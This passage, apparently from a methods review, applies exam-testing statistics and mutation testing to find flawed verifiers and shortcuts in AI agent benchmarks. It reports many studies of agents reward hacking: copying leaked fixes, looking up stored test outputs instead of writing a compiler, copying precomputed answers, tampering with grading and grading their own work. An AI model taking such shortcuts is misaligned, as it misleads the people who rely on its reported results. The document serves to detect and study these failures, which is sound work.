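The pass rates of 92%, 75% and 40% include passes by shortcut, although they seem to separate strong agents from weak ones very well. Recognising the tested inputs attracts mainly weak agents, as a good distractor would, but the verifier accepts it. Copying the leaked fix becomes more common as ability rises, as choosing the right answer would. In an exam, a tester would suspect a second correct answer from this pattern. Here it more likely means that stronger agents are better at finding the fix, so a positive correlation with ability does not show that a route is legitimate.

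The nearest thing to a real table of this kind comes from Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests check features one at a time. A second set, which the agents never see, checks whether the same features work together. In a database task, for example, the visible tests cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test requires both in one query. The difference between the two pass rates is the measure of interest:

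Gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed clearly. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for weaker models and bigger programs. The 90th percentile of this gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although code size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

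Zhao and colleagues also sorted the finished programs into four groups: genuine solutions, programs whose features work only in isolation, programs that miss unusual cases, and deliberate exploits. Weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more programs of the second kind, which makes that group much like an ordinary distractor. One program in that group, a database, passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

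Deliberate exploits were rare, but one was extreme. An agent asked to write a C compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests and looked them up, scoring 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search program managing the run discarded that version because its visible score was lower.

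Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That label is too broad if reward hacking requires a knowing choice, as Luo and colleagues propose, because a programmer who tried and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap. Zhao's team itself describes the isolated features as something other than deliberate cheating. The team also gave agents visible tests of combined features to see whether the gap would close. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly moved on several others. On those other tasks, the agents probably could not do the harder work even when they knew about it. So although the gap is a good measure of how far the visible tests overstate success, it doesn't reliably show how often agents exploit them.

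Thaman separates the two questions by scoring success and shortcuts independently. The tasks in Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, include cleaning data, tracing faults through server logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing lost files. A grader outside the agent's environment recomputes the right answer, and fixed rules applied to the log of commands and file accesses sort any exploits into six categories:

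- taking the answer from files that happen to be nearby
- tampering with the code that does the measuring
- faking an intermediate step to skip the work
- satisfying a shallow format check without the required content
- tailoring the solution to visible test cases
- disrupting the grading

A run can reach the correct answer through an exploit. In one task, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log, but it found a file of precomputed answers beside the log and copied them. This took two steps, while extracting the identifiers from the log takes about eight. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand and found that three of the 50 flagged by the rules were false alarms and that none of the 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit.

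The results for 13 models show that weaker models do not necessarily take more shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, and no exploits. o3 had the second-highest success rate, 87.9%, and the second-highest exploit rate, 11.8%. Across all 13 models, the two rates correlate at about 0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Training seems to matter more. Two DeepSeek models built on the same base had exploit rates of 0.6% and 13.9%. The developer trained the second mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

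Difficulty also affected which route agents took. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks by adding data, decoys and tighter limits while leaving the same shortcuts available. No model's exploit rate fell, and o3's rose to 19.6%. In exam terms, the same distractor became more attractive as the right answer became harder to reach. A table of routes therefore depends on the version of the task as well as on the agents.

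Researchers usually name the routes in a route table after seeing the attempts, whereas test developers fix an exam's options before anyone takes it. A researcher could count copying from the version history and copying from the web as one route or two. A 5% threshold means little when that choice can push a route above or below it. Someone also has to assign each attempt to a route from its code or transcript, and judges can disagree.

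Bock's model is even harder to apply, because it needs fixed categories and usually hundreds of responses to each item. SpecBench reports about 2,000 runs, which cost roughly $39,000. Each task had fewer than 70 runs, spread over several models and search methods. Such data can probably support no more than a plain table with three or four broad routes.

### Writing wrong solutions on purpose

A benchmark designer can also write wrong answers in advance, much as an exam writer does. The designer gives them to the verifier instead of the examinees and checks that the verifier rejects every one.

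Software engineers call this mutation testing. They make a small change meant to break a working program, then run the program's tests on the changed version, called a "mutant". If every test still passes, the tests have missed the fault, unless the change was harmless. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch, excluding harmless ones. The table applies this method to the login task, whose verifier runs one test with an empty password, one with a missing password, and the project's existing tests.

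| Wrong solution | Test that catches it |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Both new tests |
| Refuses every login | The existing test of a successful login |
| Blocks an empty password but not a missing one | The missing-password test |
| Blocks both, but admits a user who types only spaces | None |

The verifier catches three of the four, a mutation score of 75%. To catch the fourth, the designer could add a test with a password made of spaces. The designer should first decide whether the bug report requires handling such passwords, because a test that goes beyond the instructions will fail agents that followed them.

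Programming teachers already use this method, which is a documented link between educational testing and software. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) describes a system that marks students' code by comparing its output with that of a reference solution on random inputs. To find out how many inputs are needed, the system introduces small faults into the reference solution, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs inputs until it has exposed all of them. In one exercise, it took 21 rounds to expose nine faulty versions.

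Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, did the same for two benchmarks in which agents use everyday apps or business software. Abrich edited correct runs by hand and confirmed the effect of each edit separately from the verifier. Some edits left out work or entered a wrong value. The verifiers caught every one that did any harm. Other edits completed the task and then did something nobody had asked for, and here the results were much worse:

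- On AppWorld, the tests passed six runs in which a repeated action had demonstrably changed the data a second time. In one, the agent sent a coworker the same payment request twice.
- On WorkArena, the verifier passed all 36 valid runs in which the agent filled in an extra field, when it checked the form only once after submission.

Both benchmarks checked that the requested change had happened, but they didn't reliably check that everything else had stayed the same. For AppWorld, Abrich fixed the problem by counting the new records, which rejected all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs. The figures don't measure how often agents make these mistakes, because Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code. They do show that the flaws a designer can find depend on which wrong solutions they test, since someone who tested only for missing work would have concluded that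 both verifiers were sound.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) test whether a set of wrong solutions is varied enough by deleting one of the verifier's checks and seeing whether the verifier now accepts a solution it should reject. If it doesn't, none of the wrong solutions tests that check. On command-line tasks, they make wrong solutions by doing nothing, by stopping the reference solution partway, and by corrupting one of its output files.

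A verifier that rejects everything would get a perfect mutation score. *VerifierBench* (2026) therefore combines wrong solutions with the reference solution and valid alternatives, which expose verifiers that accept only the reference. The paper also reports a flaw outside the tests. The software that read the results of 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, counted skipped tests as passes, so those tasks had to be removed.

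Language models make it practical to write wrong solutions in large numbers. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long changes to large software systems, used 1,688 of them. To make each wrong solution, or mutant, a model altered one section of the written proposal for a change and then rewrote the reference solution to match, so that the mutant contained a plausible misunderstanding. The mutation score, which is the share of mutants the tests reject, was 61% for the original tests and 96% after the designers strengthened them. The second figure is inflated because the designers used the same mutants to find gaps in the tests, so a fresh set would give a fairer measure.

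### Weak and overly strict tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its tests from the change that originally fixed each bug. The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests may not catch mistakes in a different one. Several groups have looked for wrong patches that the benchmark accepts.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined passing patches from three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the original fix, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong. Of the 77 such patches they inspected, 28.6% were certainly incorrect.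 They estimate that 11% of passing patches were wrong and that this inflated the tools' scores by about six points.

Some wrong patches passed because of faults in the program that reads the test log, and stronger tests would not have fixed those faults. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 345 wrong patches that two versions of the benchmark had accepted, 169 of them on Verified. Of those 169, additional tests exposed 92 and correcting the log-reading program exposed 79, with a few in both counts.

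The study closest to mutation testing is Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*. Their method has four main steps:

1. A language model adds tests for parts of the code that the original fix affects but the existing tests never run.
2. A model writes patches that are subtly wrong but pass the original tests.
3. Three models vote on whether each patch really behaves differently from the correct fix.
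4. If a wrong patch survives, a model writes a test to reject it. If the tests reject a patch that is actually correct, a model loosens them.

The researchers applied the strengthened tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard. The tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), from 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem. Most of these look like ordinary mistakes, so although the patches should not have passed, reward hacking was probably not the cause.

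New tests can also be too strict. On 53 tasks, the strengthened tests at first required details of the original fix that a correct solution might not share. The researchers found these cases by hand and corrected them. Without those tasks, the tests would still have rejected 1,683 patches, about 15%, so the main finding does not depend on the corrections. The 11% from the earlier study and the 20% here come from different agents and different definitions of a wrong patch, and the true share on today's leaderboards could lie outside that range.

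In February 2026, OpenAI gave two reasons for no longer reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Models had seen some of the tasks and solutions during training, and many of the tests made the opposite error, rejecting correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks, and these problems made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible for an agent that had done the job properly:

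- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of implementation, such as a function name that the instructions never mention.
- In 18.8%, they checked for features that the instructions did not ask for.
- Another 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI does not report that the flawed tests also accepted wrong solutions, but its audit was unlikely to discover this because it covered only tasks that a model often failed. Its findings are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, who started from solutions that passed. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, which would be about 16% of the full benchmark of 500 if none of the unaudited tasks had such flaws.

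Overly strict tests, like the item about Jupiter and Saturn, deny credit to able candidates who give a good answer. Agents can also pass them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the instructions did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. An agent with the same programming skill but without that memory would have failed. A designer who adds a very specific test to prevent one kind of unearned pass may therefore make another kind more likely.

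### Planting a shortcut and counting who takes it

Exam writers include distractors to see which examinees choose them. A benchmark designer can plant a shortcut for the same purpose, and Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench does this with a folder of solutions. Knowing in advance what the shortcut looks like avoids much of the difficulty of identifying solution routes afterwards.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, hid shortcuts in data and asked agents to build a model that predicted the values in a public test set as accurately as possible. A hidden test set without the shortcuts showed whether any improvement was real. *BAITBENCH* tested seven frontier agents on three kinds of task, and two language models judged whether each final solution was reward hacking.

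| Type of task | Shortcut | Judged reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sources | The same source, such as a user or device, appears in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can look up its past values | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicates | Rows in the public test set have close copies in the training data with the same answer | 72.5% |
| No signal | The answers are coin flips, so an agent can beat 50% consistently only by fitting the public answers | 16.3% |

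The judges labelled 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate is low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that recorded some, the rate was 46.8%. A third judge, from a model family that was not taking part, labelled 59.5% of runs as reward hacking, so the result does not seem to depend on which model judged the runs.

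The 82.5% rate depends on what counts as reward hacking. The judges were told to include ordinary optimisation that exploited the flaw, whatever the agent intended. Agents were told to minimise error on the public set, and using a customer's past behaviour to predict their next purchase is normal practice. Some of the 82.5% is therefore probably competent work towards a badly chosen goal. But this cannot explain all of it, because agents in half of the runs were explicitly warned against such leaks, and the rate in those runs was still 54%.

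In runs that both judges had labelled as reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time. This is limited evidence of intent, because an agent can notice a shortcut and still consider it valid. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of these runs and questioned its validity in only 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 35% and submitted the solution anyway, which is much closer to a knowing choice.

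Different shortcuts attract different models. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on text-based games, such as Wordle and Battleship, in which they had planted four kinds of shortcut. The shortcuts were in a simulated set of files, and the software automatically recorded when an agent used one.

| Planted shortcut | Average rate | Range across models |
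|---|---|---|
| A file containing the solution | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| A bug in the game's rules | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| A file revealing the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| A file for altering what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 28% of its runs. GLM-5.1 opened the solution file in 10% of runs and read the opponent's instructions in 60%. If a designer had planted only one of these shortcuts, the models' ranking would have depended heavily on which one. The models also took shortcuts more often as a game became harder, which agrees with Thaman's results.

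A planted shortcut that nobody takes is harder to interpret than a distractor that nobody chooses. Every examinee can see a distractor printed on the page, but an agent may never discover a file several folders down. Roth and colleagues found that models used shortcuts less often when the shortcuts were better hidden. A low rate of use could therefore mean that an agent behaved well, that it did not search hard, or that it could solve the task without the shortcut. A high rate does not prove intent, because an agent may trigger a planted bug by accident or open a file out of curiosity.

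The larger limitation is that the designer plants the shortcut. The 57.1% in BAITBENCH measures how readily agents use three flaws the researchers planted, not how many flaws an ordinary benchmark contains. Thaman's experiment is closer to ordinary conditions. Its baseline follows the common practice of leaving grading scripts and answer-related files near the agent's workspace, and Thaman reports adding no other weaknesses. Exploit rates there ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison cannot show how much of BAITBENCH's higher rate is due to planting.

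*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of how common natural flaws are in existing tasks. Researchers told three frontier models to look for exploits in 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the verifier's code. The models found an exploit in 22% of the tasks, and in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Multiplying the two figures (0.22 × 0.57, or about 13%) does not give the share of ordinary tasks that agents pass by exploits, because the models in the audit were trying to cheat, while an agent in BAITBENCH could come across the shortcut during normal work. An agent that is trying to finish a task might never find most of the exploits in the audit, or might find them and not use them. A reliable estimate has to come from passes on unmodified tasks, where nobody has told the agent to cheat or planted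 anything for it to find.

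## Item statistics across models, and why they can miss shortcuts

Pass/fail results on unmodified tasks can reveal a bad task even when nobody knows how the agents approached it. If weak agents pass a task and strong agents fail it, the task is probably flawed. Educational testers check every item for this pattern, which requires only a table with a row for each examinee, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. Leaderboards that publish results for each task already provide such a table.

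### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

An item's difficulty is measured by the share of examinees who pass it, so a higher figure means an easier item. Item discrimination is how well success on the item separates strong examinees from weak ones. The usual measure is the item-rest correlation, the correlation between passing the item and the score on all the other items. Testers use the same formula for answer options in distractor analysis. A simpler measure, the discrimination index, subtracts the success rate of the lowest-scoring 27% of examinees from that of the highest-scoring 27%. *Item Discrimination Indices* gives the cut-offs that the psychologist Robert Ebel proposed in 1954, which count 0.4 or more as high and less than 0.2 as low.

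Item response theory describes the same properties with a curve. Its three-parameter logistic model gives the chance that an examinee of ability θ passes:

P(pass | θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. The lower asymptote, c, is the chance that an examinee with almost no ability passes, usually by guessing. If a four-option item has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, an examinee with θ = −3 passes 29% of the time, one with θ = 0 passes 63% and one with θ = 3 passes 96%. The simpler Rasch model fixes a at 1 and c at 0, so the chance of passing depends only on ability and difficulty.

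A null agent gives a rough measure of c, which is close to 0 for the login task and 1 for the impossible airline requests that a do-nothing agent passes. But c reflects only shortcuts that even the weakest agents can use. If only capable agents can find a leaked solution, c stays at 0, and the leak makes the task look easier (a lower b) or more discriminating (a higher a).

### How a low correlation exposes a bad item

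Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, explain why a sound item should have a positive correlation. A benchmark that reports a single average score assumes, in effect, that one underlying ability accounts for the results. The chance of passing every item then rises with that ability. If Xⱼ is 1 for a pass on item j and 0 for a failure, and pⱼ(θ) is the chance of passing at ability θ, then for any two items

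Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Cov(pⱼ(θ), pₖ(θ)) ≥ 0

The covariance can't be negative because both chances rise with θ. The same is true of the sum of these covariances over all the other items, so the item-rest correlation can't be negative either, apart from sampling error. A clearly negative correlation therefore means an assumption has failed. The marked answer may be wrong, as with the question about Jupiter, or the item may test a different ability from the rest, in which case it may still be sound.

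Truong and colleagues applied this idea to nine benchmarks, with results from 40 to 91 language models on each. They picked the 50 items on each benchmark that had the weakest correlations with other items and asked reviewers, including doctors and a native Thai speaker, to check them for ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faulty grading. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had flaws. On one question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

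Weaker models had passed some of the items undeservedly. One item in a safety benchmark asked for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", using "bird" as slang for a woman. A good model should avoid the stereotype, but models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better. The reviewers also found a familiar cue in MMLU. Many models favour "All of the above", which was usually correct, so they did unusually well on some hard questions.

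The 84% doesn't measure how many bad items the method misses. An earlier review had labelled 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, and no single statistic flagged them all. But a reviewer using the method found 16 bad questions that the earlier review had missed.

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, tried to improve on ordinary correlations. For each pair of items, they predicted the score on one from the score on the other, using the best-fitting curve that never falls. They recorded the share of variation the curve explained, with a minus sign if the two items tended to move in opposite directions. An item's coefficient is the average of these values over all the other items. They judged each statistic by how often it ranked a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one,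 so random ranking would score 0.5.

| Statistic | MMLU school maths | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects | Human test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New coefficient | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Item-rest correlation | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Discrimination (a) from item response theory | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The new coefficient is clearly better on school maths and on the human test, and about the same elsewhere. These figures may make all three statistics look better than they are, because many of the labels come from the review by Truong and colleagues, who used correlations to choose which items to examine. Reviewers were less likely to see a flawed item if it had a healthy correlation, and an item they missed would count as good in the comparison.

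Hardy and colleagues include "spurious cues" among the flaws they want to detect, and they expect such flaws to weaken an item's relationship with the other items. That expectation is reasonable for a cue that helps weak models. But their coefficient is little more than a signed squared correlation when items are scored only as pass or fail, so it should miss the same shortcuts that ordinary correlations miss.

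A third study, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), calculated difficulty and item-rest correlations for 66 models on 567 MMLU items and for 72 newer models on 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. One MMLU item had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near or below zero, and on these, some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse than weaker models. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of poorly discriminating items, as its designers intended, but some remained despite expert review. Part of the improvement could come from the different set of models.

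None of these three studies included agentic tasks. Researchers have applied item response theory to agents, but for other purposes. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fitted Rasch models to results from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a benchmark that tests whether agents can make programs faster. They wanted to predict how hard a new task would be without paying for more runs, since one evaluation on SWE-bench Verified costs about $350–500. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) used similar methods to reduce the cost of testing on four versions of SWE-bench. A model fitted only to passes and failures treats a copied fix as a success, so a leak will make the task look easier and the agents that used it look more able.

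### How a leak can look like good discrimination

The argument that these statistics can miss shortcuts has three premises:

1. The item-rest correlation depends on who passes a task, and not on how they pass it.
2. Stronger agents are more likely than weaker ones to pass a leaky task by the shortcut.
3. Scores on the rest of the benchmark reflect how strong the agents are.

If all three are true, strong agents pass the leaky task and weak agents fail it, so the task appears to discriminate well. The derivation above shows that a sound item will have a positive correlation. But it requires only that the chance of passing rises with ability, for whatever reason, so an unsound item can have one too.

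The table gives results for eight invented models. On the leaky task, every pass comes from copying a published fix.

| Model | Passes on 20 other tasks | Leaky task | Sound task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | Pass | Pass |
| B | 16 | Pass | Pass |
| C | 14 | Pass | Fail |
| D | 12 | Pass | Pass |
| E | 10 | Fail | Pass |
| F | 8 | Fail | Fail |
| G | 6 | Fail | Fail |
| H | 4 | Fail | Fail |

Half of the models pass each task, so the two are equally difficult. The standard deviation of the scores on the other tasks is 4.583. On the leaky task, the models that passed average 15 on the other tasks and those that failed average 7. On the sound task, the averages are 14 and 8. The correlations are therefore:

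Leaky task: r = (15 − 7)/4.583 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.87

Sound task: r = (14 − 8)/4.583 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.65

Both values are far above Ebel's threshold for high discrimination (which he set for a related index), and the leaky task's is higher. The difference isn't important, because if C had passed the sound task and E had failed it, the two columns would be identical, and any statistic calculated from them would be the same for both tasks.

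Fixing the leak could even make the task look worse. Suppose only A can solve the task honestly. The fix then lowers the pass rate from 50% to 12.5% and the correlation from 0.87 to 0.58. A designer who judged the fix by these figures might undo it.

Item statistics can also make a sound task look bad if the other tasks leak. Suppose A and B score high on the 20 other tasks by copying, while C, D, E and F are the best at programming and the only ones to pass the sound task. The models that passed it and those that failed it would both average 11 on the other tasks, so the correlation would be 0. A designer following the usual rule would discard the sound task and keep the leaky ones. This could happen in practice, since Cursor's audit found that most of one model's passes on SWE-bench Pro relied on copied fixes.

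Educational testers have known for decades that a test item can discriminate too well. Masters explained in *Item discrimination* (1988) that this can happen when an item is sensitive to a second, unwanted trait that rises with the target skill, and he named test-wiseness as one such trait. In *Undesirable Item Discrimination* (1993), he describes a German listening test that researchers in the Netherlands gave to native speakers and Dutch students. One item discriminated between the two groups unusually well. It was based on a conversation about German politics, which gave the native speakers an advantage because they knew the politics as well as the language. The test's developer deleted the item. This evidence comes from human tests, and applying it to leaky agentic tasks is an inference.

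### Whether stronger agents take more shortcuts

The premise about stronger agents is the weakest of the three. In humans, test-wiseness seems to grow with schooling. Crehan, Slakter and Koehler (1974), in *Longitudinal Studies of Test-Wiseness*, tested 539 students in grades 5 to 11 twice, two years apart, on four kinds of cue, including absurd options and words shared by the question and the correct answer. Scores rose significantly in four of five comparisons, and test-wiseness was a fairly stable characteristic. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't show that the strongest students within a grade were the most test-wise. Scores on reading questions answered without the passage are more relevant, and these rose with verbal ability in both Berlin and the United States.

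Studies of flawed exam items give less support. For *Effects of Violating Item Construction Principles* (1972), McMorris, Brown and colleagues wrote two forms of a social studies test in which half the items had a cue, a grammatical error or a length fault. The faults made items easier but hardly changed the test's reliability or its correlations with achievement and intelligence. Pham and colleagues found that medical questions had an average discrimination index of 0.29 when the correct answer was the longest option and 0.25 when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education* reports that option length was only weakly related to discrimination.

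The simplest explanation is that these cues helped weak and strong students about equally, although Pham and colleagues had too few items of each type to rule out a moderate difference. The studies therefore don't show that strong students gain more from cues, but a tester who looked only at discrimination would probably have missed the flaws in these items.

For agents, it helps to separate finding a shortcut from using it:

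P(shortcut used) = P(found) × P(used | found)

More capable agents are probably more likely to find shortcuts, because finding them takes skill. Whether an agent uses a shortcut it has found seems to depend more on its training and instructions.

The evidence on agents is mixed, as one would expect if both factors matter. Luo and colleagues found that confirmed violations generally rose across several generations of models and then fell sharply in the two newest. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking declined with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, though it couldn't rule out that the behaviour had moved to harder tasks. In Thaman's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used no exploits and succeeded on 86.2% of tasks, while GPT-4o used a few and succeeded on 79.5%.

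Reward hacking can also vary more by developer than by model strength. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) recorded 1.6 instances of reward hacking per run for GLM-5.2 and 0.8 for Kimi K3, compared with 0.3 and 0.1 for two GPT models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly wrote training data based on the test items they had failed, while the GPT models more often repeated the same method with different random seeds and kept the best score.

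Whether models take shortcuts may depend mostly on the task. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 models each attempted 38 research tasks without any instruction to cheat. They reward-hacked in 30.5% of attempts on tasks that covered a research pipeline and in 2.9% of attempts on more specific tasks. On one task, every model that ran the certification step had built its own evaluation and graded itself. If every model passes such a task, the item-rest correlation can't be calculated, and the task looks easy.

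The correlation of a leaky task therefore depends on which agents happen to use the leak:

| Result on the leaky task | Item-rest correlation | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agents pass by the shortcut and weak agents fail | High | A good task |
| Nearly every agent passes | Near zero or undefined | An easy task |
| Weak agents pass by the shortcut and strong agents fail | Negative | A task that needs review |
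| Agents from one developer pass by the shortcut | Depends on how strong those agents are | Could be any of these |

A task can also move from one row to another without changing. On Luo and colleagues' matched tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. If a newer model stops copying but scores well elsewhere, the correlation of such tasks will fall. In the invented example, if A and B stopped copying and then failed the leaky task, its correlation would drop from 0.87 to 0.25, so the statistic would flag the task only after the best models had stopped exploiting its flaw.

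Even this late warning may not appear. The sealed experiments showed that strong agents can often solve a task honestly once they can't copy the answer. In that case they still pass, and the correlation stays high.

### What the statistics can still find

Masters recommends investigating items with unusually high discrimination as well as unusually low. This is a sensible addition to the usual checks, but high discrimination is weaker grounds for suspicion when the agents differ greatly in strength, because many sound tasks will then separate them well.

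Looking for passes that an agent's general ability doesn't explain may be more useful. Suppose a Rasch model predicts that an agent has a 5% chance of passing each of ten hard tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of passing six or more is about three in a million, so an agent that does so has probably had help that the model doesn't account for. Tasks from the same software project aren't fully independent, so this figure overstates the certainty, but the passes would still be worth examining. This method works best when only some agents can reach the leak. If all the strong agents can, their passes will look normal under the model.

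Grouping items that behave alike across models can also reveal a shortcut. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* did this with simple deduction questions, such as working out which animal a wolf called Emily fears. The questions should all test the same skill, but they formed three groups that depended on the correct answer. One group contained only questions with the answer "sheep", and another contained almost only questions with the answer "wolf". Differences between models partly reflected which animals they tended to name. A similar analysis of agentic tasks might group tasks that share a leak, such as an exposed version history, although none of these studies has tried it.

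Educational testers compare groups more directly with a method called differential item functioning. An item functions differentially if people of equal ability have different chances of passing it because they belong to different groups. The item about German politics may be an example. For agents, the two groups could be those with and without access to a suspected cue. This use is an analogy, and Hardy and colleagues explicitly exclude such comparisons from their method.

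The following invented results come from 80 attempts at one task, with agents grouped by their scores on other tasks.

| Agents | Passes with web access | Passes without web access |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Weak | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

A standard measure, the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, compares the two conditions within each band of ability and then combines the bands:

OR = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

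In each band, A and B are the passes and failures with access, C and D are the passes and failures without it, and N is the number of attempts. The ratio here is (18 × 10/40 + 6 × 16/40) / (2 × 10/40 + 14 × 4/40) = 6.9/1.9 = 3.6. Among agents of similar strength, the odds of passing are more than three times as high with web access. If access made no difference, the ratio would be about 1.

The same table shows how a leak can improve discrimination. The strong agents' pass rate is 30 percentage points above the weak agents' without web access, and 60 points above it with access. By Ebel's standard, the leak turns a moderately discriminating task into a highly discriminating one.

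This comparison resembles the cue-dependence index, which compares the same agent with and without a cue. Grouping agents by ability lets evaluators use leaderboard results where different agents had different access. Web access may help a little on every task by letting agents read documentation, so a task with a much higher odds ratio than the others is the one to investigate for a leak.

The scores used to group the agents must come from tasks that don't leak. Otherwise, web access will raise those scores too, and the comparison will match weaker agents that have access with stronger agents that don't, which can hide the leak. Where possible, designers should run each agent both with and without access. Testers can't do this with human groups, such as native speakers of German, because they can't assign a student's native language.

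### Few models, related models and changing harnesses

A human exam may have thousands of examinees, but AI benchmarks often have results from fewer than 100 models. The correlation of 0.65 from eight models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.9, so it gives almost no information about the task. With 70 models, a correlation of 0.3 would still have an interval of about 0.1 to 0.5. These calculations assume that the models are independent, but many share training data and methods. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Few agentic benchmarks are likely to have that many comparable results, given the cost of each run.

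The choice of models also affects which items look bad. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models by performance, collected 20 answers to every question from each model, and flagged questions on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K, they flagged 3.8% of questions using one family of Qwen models, 8.9% using a newer Qwen family and 28.1% using a mixture of models. The questions were the same, so much of this variation must come from the models.

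The psychometrician Tristan Lopez similarly says that the discrimination index describes the sample of examinees, not the item. The index is low when examinees are all of similar ability or when the test is much too easy or too hard for them. If most frontier agents pass nearly every task, a low index may not mean that a task is flawed.

Agents also depend on a harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Ge and colleagues allow for this by giving the model and the scaffold separate abilities:

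P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)))

The formula assumes that a scaffold raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. But a scaffold that exposes the version history may help a lot on tasks whose solutions leak through it and very little on the rest. The formula would spread that benefit across all the tasks, overestimating how much the scaffold helps in general and underestimating how much it helps on the leaky ones. Comparing the predicted and actual results for each scaffold could reveal the problem, but only if several models had used each scaffold.

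Harnesses and their settings also change between evaluations. Luo and colleagues did not standardise access to the internet or version history across the models they compared, and they warn that configuration changes might have contributed to the recent fall in violations. A table of passes and failures can't show whether an agent stopped using a shortcut that was still available or lost access to it.

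## Reading the record of how a task was passed

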